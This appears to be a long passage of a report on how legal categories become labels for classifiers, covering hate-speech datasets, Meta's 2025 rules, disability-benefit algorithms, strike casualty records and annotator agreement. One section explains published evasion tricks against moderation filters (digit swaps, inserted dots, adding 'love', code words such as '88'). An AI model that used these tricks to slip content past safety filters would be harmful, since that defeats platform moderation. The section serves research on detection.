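| Labellers | Ten law students | Three people with legal or criminological training | Six prosecutors (351 posts), trained students and staff (839) |
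| Agreement | Alpha 0.62 | Average kappa 0.19 (Greece), 0.42 (Italy), 0.43 (UK) | Kappa 0.61 and 0.81 in the two trained groups |
| Posts judged to break a rule | 22 of the first 488 | All three agreed on 4 (Greece), 9 (Italy), 8 (UK) | About 46 per cent |
| Best model result | GPT-4, macro-F1 of 41 per cent | Wrong by about half a step on a four-step scale | Llama 70B, 83 per cent accuracy |

Luo and colleagues took their first posts from existing datasets to compare the old labels with the new ones. In three of those datasets, 25 of 50 sampled posts had originally been labelled hateful, but the law students found that only two broke any of the eleven definitions. In one post that lost its label, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to someone who can be deported at will. The researchers regarded this as discrimination but not hate speech. In a fourth dataset, however, the number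 of posts labelled hateful rose from eight to ten out of 20, so the legal label was not just a stricter version of the old one.

A post in this dataset gets a positive label if it breaks one platform's rules, even if it is not a crime. Nine of the eleven definitions describe such similar behaviour that the researchers treated them alike in the second round of labelling. These nine differ mainly in which groups they protect. Real violations were so rare that the students edited innocent posts into hateful ones to provide more examples.

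Crowdworkers had already labelled all 100 tweets that Korre and colleagues used as hate speech, but the three judges unanimously found fewer than ten prosecutable under each country's law. Many of the tweets attacked women, but the Italian law did not cover gender. The judges also found it hard to tell from a single tweet whether it could incite violence. One tweet said "Deport them all!" with the hashtag #BuildThatWall. Two judges thought the motive was not necessarily racial, while the third considered the date, the political climate and the border wall with Mexico, and thought the tweet was prosecutable.

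Korre and colleagues suggest clearer instructions on whether to use such background. Telling annotators to ignore politics would probably raise agreement, but only by removing context, one of the six Rabat factors, which would make the labels less faithful to the law.

The German prosecutors distinguished between comments that look much alike. They treated a call to shoot Muslims as criminal, but "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!" on its own as protected opinion. Writing out the Nazi salute was always an offence. "Rotfront verrecke", a Nazi-era curse on the communist Red Front, was not necessarily an offence without a clear far-right context, and deciding for certain would require checking the author's profile and history. Kums and colleagues had put that phrase on a list of illegal phrases when they searched the platform X for examples.

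All six prosecutors reportedly agreed on their labels. The trained groups sometimes could not agree even after discussion, for example about a comment that praised the murder of police officers without making clear which murder it meant. The researchers left such comments out of the final dataset, which gives a model clearer examples to learn from but removes the comments that would show how it handles uncertain cases. The paper reports 1,090 comments and nine criminal provisions, but its two batches add up to 1,190 comments and it lists ten provisions.

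People tend to agree more about the parts of a legal test than about the result. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall and colleagues, 2022) split EU rules on incitement into simple questions that people without legal training could answer. Korre and colleagues report that agreement (kappa) was between 0.52 and 0.70 for the target group and the type of conduct, but only 0.33 to 0.43 for whether the post was punishable.

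The model results look weaker when compared with a program that always gives the same answer. Luo and colleagues' enlarged dataset contained 165 posts that violated a definition, 38 that were unclear and about 2,000 that were harmless. A program that always answered "does not violate" would be right 91 per cent of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 32 per cent. GPT-4 was right 92.5 per cent of the time and had a macro-F1 of 41 per cent. It also made errors of severity, such as identifying advocacy of genocide in a post that called women objects.

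Always answering "not prosecutable" for the tweets judged under Italian law would give an average error of 0.76 of a step. The best model that Korre and colleagues trained on the tweets had an average error of 0.44. Llama 3, given neither examples nor the text of the law, had an average error of 1.84, which is worse than that constant answer.

### What later models achieve

Later studies tested newer models on different German posts, so their scores do not directly measure progress on these three datasets. The closest comparison is a 2026 competition to identify criminal insult and defamation in tweets from a right-wing extremist network. The winning entry, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), classified each tweet by a vote among nine trained models and reached a macro-F1 of 83 per cent.

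Models that had only instructions and a few examples did worse. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, found that the best of four such models caught 74 per cent of the criminal tweets, but fewer than half of the tweets it flagged were criminal. The other three missed up to 57 per cent of the criminal tweets. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 ranged from 44 to 72 per cent, depending on the prompt and examples. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so current models may do better.

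A very simple program that copied the label of the most similar already labelled tweet scored 64 per cent, which suggests that shared vocabulary accounts for much of the success. Hateful posts from another community might use different words.

The labels also leave out part of the law. A factual accusation's status as defamation can depend on whether it is true, which a court has to decide from evidence. The annotation scheme therefore stops when it reaches a factual claim. Where a step had no answer, Gnadt and colleagues recorded "not punishable", on the principle that doubt favours the accused. As a result, knowingly spreading a false accusation, which carries the highest penalty of the three offences in the competition, can receive the same label as a harmless remark.

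On section 130(1), von Cossel found that models with ordinary prompts flagged too many posts. They usually caught at least nine in ten illegal posts, but only 28 to 49 per cent of the posts they flagged were illegal according to the dataset's lay annotators. Most models flagged Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post merely mentioned it, although denial falls under a different subsection that was not part of the task. Precision rose to at least 80 per cent for three of six models when they answered legal questions and a fixed decision tree combined their answers. Von Cossel has a stake in that result because he is affiliated with the company behind the method.

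### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its rules and how it enforced them. It renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and dropped several prohibitions, including one on describing women as household objects. Users could now call gay or transgender people mentally ill, which Meta justified by pointing to political and religious debate. They could also argue that women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers.

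A post that called gay people mentally ill broke Meta's rules on Monday and complied with them by Wednesday, while criminal law stayed the same. Luo and colleagues used Meta's policy as it stood in December 2022, so some labels based on it may now be wrong under Meta's rules but still right under Alberta's law.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, described the new approach to enforcement in the statement *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Until then, automated systems had looked for breaches of every policy. Meta would now concentrate them on illegal and high-severity material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe breaches, it would act only after somebody reported a post. Meta would also raise the level of confidence required for its systems to remove content, and it had begun using language models as a second check on some posts.

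Kaplan wrote that Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That would be a precision of 80 to 90 per cent across all policies, and hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. A higher threshold for removal should reduce that number, but will also leave up more posts that break the rules.

Waiting for reports changes which posts Meta finds. A person who is sent a slur aimed at her can report it, but only after reading it. In a closed group whose members all enjoy the slur, probably nobody will report it. Yet the Rabat factors treat a hostile audience that agrees with the speaker as dangerous.

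Meta later said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged. The fall in mistakes is plausible, since Meta was removing less. The prevalence figure is weaker evidence that users saw no more hatred than before, because it counts only breaches of the rules in force and so excludes posts that Meta had begun to allow.

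### Evasive wording

Speakers also change their wording to get past filters, most simply by replacing letters with digits or putting gaps inside a word. One commenter in the dataset of Kums and colleagues wrote the German word for "weirdo" with full stops between the letters. In 2018 Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues showed in *All You Need Is "Love"* that several detectors of the time failed when someone removed the spaces from a hateful post and added the word "love". Current language models can overcome many such tricks.

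Codes are harder to catch because they use ordinary words and numbers. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan began writing "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. Neo-Nazis write 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but 88 can also be a birth year or a bus route. Once moderators learn a code, a platform can add it to its list, but speakers can then choose another. Gnadt and colleagues cite work on finding new codes automatically, which could help platforms list them sooner.

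Under the Rabat factors, a coded call for violence that every follower understands could be as likely to cause harm as an explicit one. The Council of Europe toolkit generally treats indirect messages as less severe, on the ground that audiences understand open ones more easily, but that reason does not apply to an audience that knows the code.

People who are often targets of hatred also disguise their words. Some lesbian users of TikTok have written "le$bian" because they feared that the app's filters would suppress the usual spelling. A classifier that learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of hatred would flag these users too.

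## Disability: from inability to work to a functional score

People who claim a disability benefit want the agency to classify them. They provide medical records, answer questions and can bring witnesses, so the agency usually knows far more about them than a moderator knows about the author of a post. The harder problem is settling what the agency has to decide, because "disability" covers several legal questions that can have different answers for the same person.

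### Three legal questions

US Social Security pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. An adult is disabled under the Social Security Act if a medical impairment leaves her unable to do "any substantial gainful activity" and will last at least twelve months or end in death. The impairment must prevent her from doing her old job and, given her age, education and experience, any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. It makes no difference whether an employer near her home has a vacancy or would hire her.

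Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as personal care and equipment. It does not replace wages, so someone with a full-time job can qualify. Under its main test, an applicant under 65 must have a permanent impairment that substantially reduces their functional capacity in at least one of six activities: communication, social interaction, learning, mobility, self-care and self-management.

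Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, can pay for care at home instead of in an institution. Once someone qualifies, the state must decide how many hours of help she needs or how large a budget to give her.

| | US Social Security | NDIS | Medicaid home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Can she do substantial work? | Does a permanent impairment substantially reduce her functional capacity? | How much help does she need at home? |
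| Form of the answer | Yes or no | Yes or no, then a budget | Hours or dollars |
| Salaried engineer who needs help to wash and dress | Not disabled | Probably eligible | Many hours, if she meets the income rules |
| Labourer of 56 with a bad back who lives independently | Quite possibly disabled | Probably not eligible | None |

An agency that trained a classifier on Social Security decisions and used it to allocate home care would therefore refuse the engineer and might send a carer to the labourer.

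### Medical and social accounts of disability

On the medical account, disability is a loss of function in a person's body or mind, which doctors can diagnose and sometimes treat. British disabled activists developed the social account in the 1970s. They argued that people have impairments, but that society disables them with stairs, inaccessible transport and employers who will not hire them. On this account, a lift can remove much of a wheelchair user's disability without changing her impairment.

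The World Health Organization's classification of functioning combines the two accounts. It distinguishes capacity, what a person can do in a standard setting, from performance, what she does in her own surroundings with the help and equipment she has. Capacity is easier to standardise because an assessor can give everyone the same tasks, but performance is closer to what a home-care agency needs to know.

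American law also draws on both accounts. A claimant needs a medical impairment, but a poor education can help her claim. She does not count as disabled in law just because employers refuse to hire her for using a wheelchair, however many do so. Each of these rules depends partly on a view of what society can fairly expect of someone who is ill or in pain, and a medical examination cannot settle that question.

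### The five steps

Social Security examiners apply the definition in five steps, using software that the agency requires.

| Step | What the examiner decides | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current work | Whether the claimant earns more than a set amount, $1,690 a month for most people in 2026 | Little, if her earnings are clear |
| 2. Severity | Whether an impairment significantly limits basic work activities and will last long enough | Some |
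| 3. Listed impairments | Whether her condition meets or medically equals an entry in the agency's list | Little for an eyesight measurement, much more for a "marked" limitation |
| 4. Past work | Whether she could still do a job she held in the last five years | A good deal |
| 5. Other work | Whether she could adjust to other work | Little if a published rule fits her case, more if none does |

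At the first step, the agency denies claimants who earn too much, and at the second, those with no severe impairment. At the third, it approves claimants who meet a listing, without considering what jobs they could do. Everyone else goes on to the last two steps.

Before the fourth step, the examiner assesses the claimant's residual functional capacity, which is the most she can still do for eight hours a day, five days a week, despite her impairments. The examiner translates medical records, doctors' opinions and the claimant's own account of her pain and fatigue into limits, such as lifting no more than ten pounds. Two careful examiners can read the same file and set different limits, so the result of the fifth step can be unreliable even when that step is little more than looking up a rule.

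### A claimant with good and bad weeks

Suppose Dana is 47 and has relapsing multiple sclerosis. She finished high school and managed a shop until she could no longer stand all day. She now earns $700 a month doing bookkeeping at home. On most days she can sit and work for six hours, but fatigue keeps her in bed on about four working days a month, and she cannot predict which ones.

Her earnings are low enough to pass the first step, and her illness is severe and lasting. She doesn't meet the listing for multiple sclerosis, because on most days her strength and balance are fairly good. Her claim therefore depends on her residual functional capacity.

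One examiner relies on a hospital visit from one of Dana's good days and finds that she can do sedentary work. She cannot go back to the shop, but the published rule for someone of her age, education and experience directs a finding of "not disabled". A second examiner believes Dana's diary and adds a finding that she will miss four days of work a month. The rule cannot settle that claim because it covers physical strength, not attendance. A vocational expert would probably say that few employers tolerate so many absences, and Dana would win her claim.

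An average would hide Dana's unpredictable absences. If a month has 22 working days, she can work on 18 of them, or 82 per cent. An employer might keep someone who worked at 82 per cent of the usual speed every day, but would probably dismiss someone who missed four days a month without warning. A questionnaire that records only what a person can "usually" do gives both workers much the same score. An attendance record from a previous job would help, but it could not show how often Dana will be ill next year.

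### The grid and the closed list

The published rules used at the fifth step are called the grid. Vocational experts used to testify at individual hearings about which jobs existed, and similar claimants got different results. In 1978 the government replaced much of that testimony with tables that combine physical capacity, age, education and work experience.

Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, challenged the grid. A hearing officer found that she could still do light work, so under the grid she was not disabled. An appeals court wanted the government to identify particular jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the agency did not have to prove again for each claimant that certain kinds of job exist in the national economy, because that is a general question. Campbell had received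 a hearing about her own abilities, and she could have offered evidence that the grid did not fit her.

The grid also has age thresholds. If Campbell had been 55, with the same back condition and work history, it would have required a finding that she was disabled. The regulations soften this by barring officials from applying the age categories mechanically to someone within a few months of the next one.

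*Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990) concerned disability benefits for children in poor families. The statute then entitled a child to benefits if she had an impairment of "comparable severity" to one that would disable an adult. The agency paid only children whose impairments met or equalled an entry in its list. An adult whose impairment did not match the list could still qualify at the last two steps of the evaluation, but a child could not. The Supreme Court held that the agency had made its test narrower than the statute. When the government objected that nobody could assess a child's working capacity, the Court answered that officials could examine how an impairment affected ordinary activities for the child's age, such as dressing, playing and going to school.

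For adults, the agency used the list only to approve claims faster, and a claimant who didn't match it could still qualify after a longer review. For children, the agency used the same kind of list to refuse claims as well. An engineer could build the adult approach into software by having it approve clear cases and send all the others to an examiner.

Congress narrowed the test after *Zebley*. In 1996 it replaced "comparable severity" with a requirement of "marked and severe functional limitations", and many children lost their benefits.

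### How answers become hours or dollars

Home-care tools have to produce an amount of care instead of a yes or no. In an invented example, a nurse scores a man from 0 to 4 on each of five daily tasks, according to how much help he needs. The state gives 15 hours of care a week for a total of 0 to 7, 30 hours for 8 to 13, and 45 hours for 14 or more. The man scores 14 and gets 45 hours. The next year, he needs as much help as before, but another nurse gives him 3 instead of 4 for getting out of bed. His total falls to 13 and he loses 15 hours of care a week.

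The state could avoid the sudden drop by awarding two and a half hours for each point. It would then have to decide whether a point for eating should count as much as a point for dressing. Some states use a statistical formula to set these weights from past budgets. But a man whose mother cared for him unpaid may have had a small budget, so the formula would treat people like him as needing little help.

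Someone also has to choose how many hours each score gets. A state that cut the hours for every score by a tenth would save money without changing anybody's answers. Upturn's *Public Benefits* reports that the group's research on Medicaid home care found the eligibility algorithms were political and budgetary tools for controlling access and were not designed to meet people's needs. That is a serious criticism if a state presents the result as a measure of need. But a state with limited money has to ration care somehow, and published hours may be fairer than hours that depend on which nurse visits.

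### Arkansas and Idaho

Bradley Ledgerwood, of Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and change position. Arkansas used to pay his parents for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, reports that the state then adopted an algorithm that cut the paid hours to 32, though his condition had not changed. His family began to consider a nursing home for him.

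Arkansas's tool sorted people into groups with fixed hours of care, much as in the example above. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software had also failed to account properly for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which led to wrong results for hundreds of people.

Ledgerwood and others won mainly on procedure. A state judge temporarily stopped Arkansas from using the tool on them, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. In 2018 the judge barred the tool altogether until the state adopted it properly, because officials had not given the public adequate notice. Notice would have let disabled people object before the cuts, but the miscoding of cerebral palsy would have remained unless somebody had spotted it.

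The courts in Idaho looked more closely at the tool itself. From 2011, an assessor filled in a form about how much help each person needed with tasks such as eating and dressing, then typed the results into a digital Budget Tool, which calculated the person's budget. Managers could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and the state did not define that phrase. In 2011 and 2012, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho began to get calls from people who did not know why their budgets had fallen. Their lawsuit grew to cover more than 4,000 people.

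The trial judge found that Idaho had built the tool from a small, unrepresentative set of data. Copying so many answers by hand also created a "high likelihood of human error". The state knew it needed to update the tool for current costs every year but did not. It never checked whether the budgets met people's needs, and it did not let them see the whole form or its results. People could hardly correct answers they had not seen, so the undefined exception for health and safety was of limited use.

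A preliminary order restored people's earlier budgets during the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2015. The trial judge ruled in 2016 that the system violated the constitutional right to due process. In a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a replacement. Brown and colleagues described the litigation as ongoing in 2020, about nine years after Idaho introduced the tool.

### What 71 lawsuits had in common

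In *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets about disability, unemployment and food benefits. She traced departures from the legally required result to flawed data, poor design choices and inherent limits of the systems.

Idaho's unrepresentative sample was a data flaw, and the decision not to let people see the whole form was a design choice. Both are easier to repair than an inherent limit. Brown and colleagues note that automated tools may stop an agency from asking follow-up questions, so a fact the form does not cover never enters the calculation. Dana's unpredictable absences could be lost this way even if every answer on her form were true.

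Gules-Guctas concludes that the errors are a systemic governance problem rather than isolated glitches. The dockets support her account of how such systems fail but cannot show how often, because people who got the right benefit had no reason to sue, and many who got the wrong one never found a lawyer.

### Australia's new definition

Australia has put a standardised test into statute, much as Congress changed the children's test in 1996. Parliament passed the new NDIS law on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

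The earlier law required "substantially reduced functional capacity" without defining it. Officials also relied on lists of diagnoses, some of which made a person likely to qualify. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), circulated by the minister responsible, argues that the lists favoured people who could afford to get a diagnosis, while others had to prove how their condition affected them. That is a good reason to replace the lists. Diagnosis is also a poor proxy for function, since two people with multiple sclerosis may need very different amounts of help.

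From January 2028, access will depend on a standardised assessment. The law defines functional capacity as a person's ability to do an activity without help from other people, assistive technology or modifications. Assessors must also exclude the effects of the person's surroundings and personal circumstances as far as possible.

Read literally, that definition would require a short-sighted applicant to take off her glasses. A Senate amendment fixed this by allowing people to use common items that they ordinarily rely on, such as glasses, hearing aids and walking sticks, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Wheelchairs are not among the examples, so someone may have to decide whether a wheelchair is "commonly used". For an applicant who cannot walk but moves around easily in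 a wheelchair, that decision could determine whether her mobility counts as substantially reduced.

The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) records a dispute over leaving a person's surroundings out of the definition. The government said it had followed the World Health Organization's (WHO's) distinction between capacity and performance. The NDIS Reform Advisory Committee replied that the change "re-medicalises an entire population", and the Australian Human Rights Commission feared that people whose needs arise from social barriers would lose access. The WHO's classification does make this distinction, but it provides for recording capacity, performance and the person's environment, whereas the new access test uses mainly capacity.

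Applicants must also show that their impairment is permanent, which now means that they have had "all appropriate treatment". In the original bill, a treatment could count as appropriate even if the applicant could not afford it or lived too far away. A later amendment limited the phrase to treatments for which public funding is available. This addresses much of the cost problem, but applicants may still live too far from a publicly funded clinic.

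The law leaves the threshold for "substantially reduced" to later rules, which need the agreement of every state and territory, but the government is already counting on the savings. The Parliamentary Library reports that 774,456 people were in the scheme in March 2026, and that the minister expected about 600,000 by the end of the decade under the new eligibility rules. A projection that the government tabled in the Senate attributes savings of A$9.3 billion over four years to "an Objective Test of Functional Capacity". Governments routinely estimate savings in advance, but if officials choose the threshold to produce these savings, the test results will depend on what the government wants to spend as well as on what applicants can do. The states have some reason to resist a severe threshold, because they must pay half the cost of new services outside the scheme.

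### What the I-CAN score determines

The government has bought a licence for the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). The tool will help set budgets for people already admitted to the scheme, a step separate from the access test. The new planning system has been delayed and is due to start on 1 April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning*.

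Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, uses a leaked staff briefing to describe the process. An assessor holds a partly structured conversation with the participant, and a questionnaire covers her personal and environmental circumstances. People with complex needs may have further assessments. The assessor checks the information with the participant and enters it into I-CAN, and the system generates a budget. Stairs at home can therefore affect how much support a person gets, even though assessors should disregard them when deciding whether she can join the scheme.

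Under the old system, software suggested a budget and staff could change it. Under the new one, staff can accept the assessment or ask for another, but cannot change the budget. The agency told Lyons that this was "not an automated system", because trained people would conduct the assessments. People do conduct the conversation, but staff have no discretion over how the recorded answers are turned into a budget. Australia's aged-care system already uses a similar assessment tool.

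Participants keep the right to an internal review and then an appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) says reviewers will consider whether the assessment captured a person's needs and whether staff applied the budget rules correctly. Reviewers will no longer examine each support in the plan separately. A participant can ask for a replacement assessment, which may raise or lower the assessed needs.

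A manager went further in the staff briefing, saying that the tribunal could order a new assessment, which only the agency could carry out, but could not rewrite the plan as it can now. The department says that the tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original official and has the same powers. Both statements can be true, because if the official cannot alter the budget, neither can the tribunal. If an assessment omits a man's seizures at night, he can argue that the assessor missed them. But if the assessor recorded them and the formula still gave him too little money for a night carer, he may have no way to challenge the amount.

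Appeals currently change many decisions. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency, 76 per cent more than the year before, and Lyons reports that the decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. The tribunal's power to change a plan has therefore mattered to thousands of people. The 73 per cent figure can't be applied to all plans, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

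If Dana lived in Australia, she could ask for an early reassessment only after a "significant and ongoing" change. The Senate removed another condition, that some changes be unanticipated, partly because some disabilities fluctuate. But a three-week relapse is not ongoing, so Dana would have to apply for a short-term variation of her plan, perhaps several times a year.

### Consistency, cost and the objections

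The government defends standard assessments partly on grounds of fairness. The department says the agency has had no standard way to collect information about people's needs, which has led to inconsistent decisions and more appeals. The agency adds that participants will no longer have to spend time and money gathering medical evidence. These are real benefits, especially for someone who cannot afford a private report. But another manager at the briefing said staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence at all, which could hurt a participant whose specialist knows something the assessor did not ask about.

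The other reason is cost. Spending on the scheme grew by 22 per cent in 2022–23 and by 11.3 per cent in the year to March 2026, and the federal, state and territory governments want annual growth of no more than 5 or 6 per cent. According to CathNews, an agency executive told a Senate committee that modelling showed the new planning system would save money. The new law also lets the minister cut funding for whole groups of supports in existing plans by a set percentage, so even an accurate assessment would not protect someone from getting less than officials have found "reasonable and necessary".

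Some objections concern the tool itself. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, complained that nobody had tested the assessment with autistic people for validity, accessibility or cultural safety. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported that a researcher's submission to the Senate questioned I-CAN's scientific basis. The manager who led the staff briefing called the tool highly respected, and Australian disability services have used it for 20 years. That record is some evidence that I-CAN describes people's support needs usefully, but using it to calculate a sum that staff cannot alter is more demanding.

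The budget calculation was still being tested in August 2026. *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, says details of the method will follow later in the year. Until the department publishes them, participants cannot work out how a given answer affects their budget.

The agency could check consistency by having two assessors separately interview the same hundred people and comparing the budgets. Close agreement would answer one complaint about the old system, but both budgets might still be too small. To find out, the agency would have to follow people after their plans began and record whether they had enough help to wash, eat and leave the house, which Idaho never did.

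## What counts as a correct label, and how much doubt is allowed

Tests of a classifier are only as reliable as the ground-truth labels they use, and the people who made those labels could have been mistaken.

### Where the labels come from

| Field | Source of the label | What the label shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Votes of paid annotators | What most of a small group thought of a post |
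| Hate speech | Decisions of prosecutors and courts | Whether officials thought they could prove a crime, or did prove one |
| Disability benefits | Past awards and refusals | What an agency decided on the evidence it had, under the rules of the time |
| Targeting | Intelligence assessments | What analysts believed about a person they had probably never met |

An official decision often settles a narrower question than whether a post was lawful, even though it looks more reliable than a vote. A prosecutor may drop a case over one post because she cannot identify the account holder, and a court may acquit the author of another because it has a reasonable doubt about intent. If an engineer labels both posts "lawful", a model trained on them will learn to treat their wording as harmless.

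The same problem arises in benefit cases. An American court reviewing a refusal of disability benefits asks whether the agency had "substantial evidence" for its decision, rather than deciding afresh whether the claimant is disabled. Substantial evidence can be less than the evidence on the other side. If two examiners reached opposite decisions on the same file, a court could uphold either, so its approval doesn't show that a refusal was correct.

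In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), research assistants labelled the arguments in court decisions, and a co-author with a legal background resolved every disagreement over labels. The paper notes that many legal datasets have only one annotator or report no figure for agreement. Users of such datasets cannot tell whether a second lawyer would have chosen the same labels.

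### Errors that appeals miss

Suppose a benefits agency refused too many people with fluctuating illnesses for ten years because its form asked only what they could "usually" do. A classifier trained on those decisions would learn to refuse such people too. If engineers then tested it on other decisions from the same period, they would count every repeated mistake as correct.

Appeals correct only some of the wrong labels. Say the agency refused 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and 100 of the wrongly refused people appealed and won. Engineers who corrected those 100 labels would still have 900 refusals in their data, 200 of them wrong. People too ill to fill in the forms are less likely to appeal, so the corrected data would be least reliable for them. Appeals also miss most mistakes in claimants' favour, since hardly anyone challenges an award they should not have received.

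A better check would have a new examiner decide a random sample of past cases without seeing the first result. This would cost more than waiting for appeals and would yield only a second opinion, but it would include people who never disputed their decisions.

### Strikes that nobody checks

A person killed in an air strike cannot appeal, and the military responsible often does not control the place where the person died. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, describes how the Pentagon (now calling itself the Department of War) investigates such deaths. The Pentagon accepted that three strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Because the areas were contested, the units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, and relied instead on intelligence, imagery and public reports.

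Even those figures are uncertain. For a strike near Saada on 28 April, the Pentagon's table gives 68 people killed and 47 injured, while the accompanying text gives 47 killed and 68 injured. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a higher count by the Costs of War Project at Brown University, which attributed 208 civilian deaths in Yemen to American strikes during President Trump's second term.

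A label can also change years later. The US military had earlier found that a 2018 American strike near El Burr in Somalia killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, US Africa Command re-examined the footage, conducted more interviews and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. A dataset built from the official record before then would have left him out.

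The Department of War doesn't count civilians who lost their protection by engaging in hostilities, so a civilian wrongly judged to have done so can be struck and then left out of the figures. Someone outside the original chain of analysis would have to find the mistake, and fewer people now have that job. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* says US Central Command cut its civilian harm team from about ten people to one while American forces were carrying out thousands of strikes in Iran.

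The Pentagon's specialist centre for protecting civilians went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. An assistant could help a small team read more reports but could not interview witnesses in Saada. Without the database, engineers will find it harder to learn what past targeting mistakes had in common.

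### What kappa measures

Where no official decision exists, researchers usually ask several people to label the same cases and measure how far they agree. Simple percentages can mislead when a category is rare. Two annotators who each call almost everything harmless will agree on most posts even if they never pick out the same hateful one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

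Suppose two annotators read 1,000 posts. Each marks 100 as hateful, and they give the same label to 920, so observed agreement is 0.92. If each had marked a tenth of the posts at random, both would have chosen "hateful" for 1 per cent of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and "not hateful" for 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

If two people each mark 100 of the same 1,000 posts for removal and agree on 92 per cent of the 1,000, they disagree on 80 posts. Each has marked 40 that the other did not, and both have marked the same 60. They therefore agree on 60 of the 140 posts that at least one of them would remove, which is fewer than half.

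Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If each annotator had marked half the posts hateful and they had still agreed on 920, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84. Comparing kappas from datasets with very different shares of hateful posts can therefore mislead.

A high kappa shows that annotators are consistent, but their labels can still be wrong. Two people who regard "queer" as an insult in every setting would agree about the gay choir's carol-singing invitation, and both would be wrong. A low kappa may mean that the annotators were careless, that the instructions were poor or that people really disagree about the concept.

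### Recording disagreement or writing it away

Most projects settle disagreement by majority vote, so a post that two of three annotators call hateful gets the same label as one that all three call hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the effect of this practice in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels matched them on about 80 per cent of unanimous posts but only 58 per cent of disputed ones.

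The crowdworkers had highlighted the words behind their choices. When two of them disagreed over whether a post was hateful or only offensive, their highlighted words overlapped by more than half in 58 per cent of pairs. They were apparently reacting to the same words but setting different thresholds for hate, so carelessness does not seem to explain most of these disputes.

Researchers have two main ways of keeping such disagreement in the training data. If two of three annotators call a post hateful, a soft label records it as two-thirds hateful. With a perspectivist method, the model learns to predict each annotator's answer separately. Muhumuza and colleagues found that neither method improved accuracy on disputed posts, and that the second reduced it to about 55 per cent. But they scored the models against the majority label, so correctly predicting a minority view would have counted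 as an error.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, also measured how well predictions matched the annotators' own judgements. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. With soft labels, the models matched the annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor the perspectivist method reliably identified which comments were contested. This is a problem for a platform that hopes to automate the easy cases and send the disputed ones to people. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using a model's low confidence to find disputed posts, but the Arabic results are a reason to test this before relying on it.

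The choice of annotators can also decide a contested label. Each panel in the Arabic study had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. If only the woman thought a comment sexist, the majority label was "not sexist". In an early trial, the researchers accepted any resident of the relevant country, but some participants' answers differed sharply from the rest. The researchers then required annotators to be citizens who were born in the country and still lived there. This requirement makes sense for a study of how people in each country judge sexism, but a platform with many migrant users might need the annotators it excludes.

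A single score may not show which mistakes a system makes. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar macro-F1 scores. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments about gender, including religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A platform that chose by score alone would not know that using GPT-5.6 Terra would silence more religious users and using the smaller models would leave up more abuse of women.

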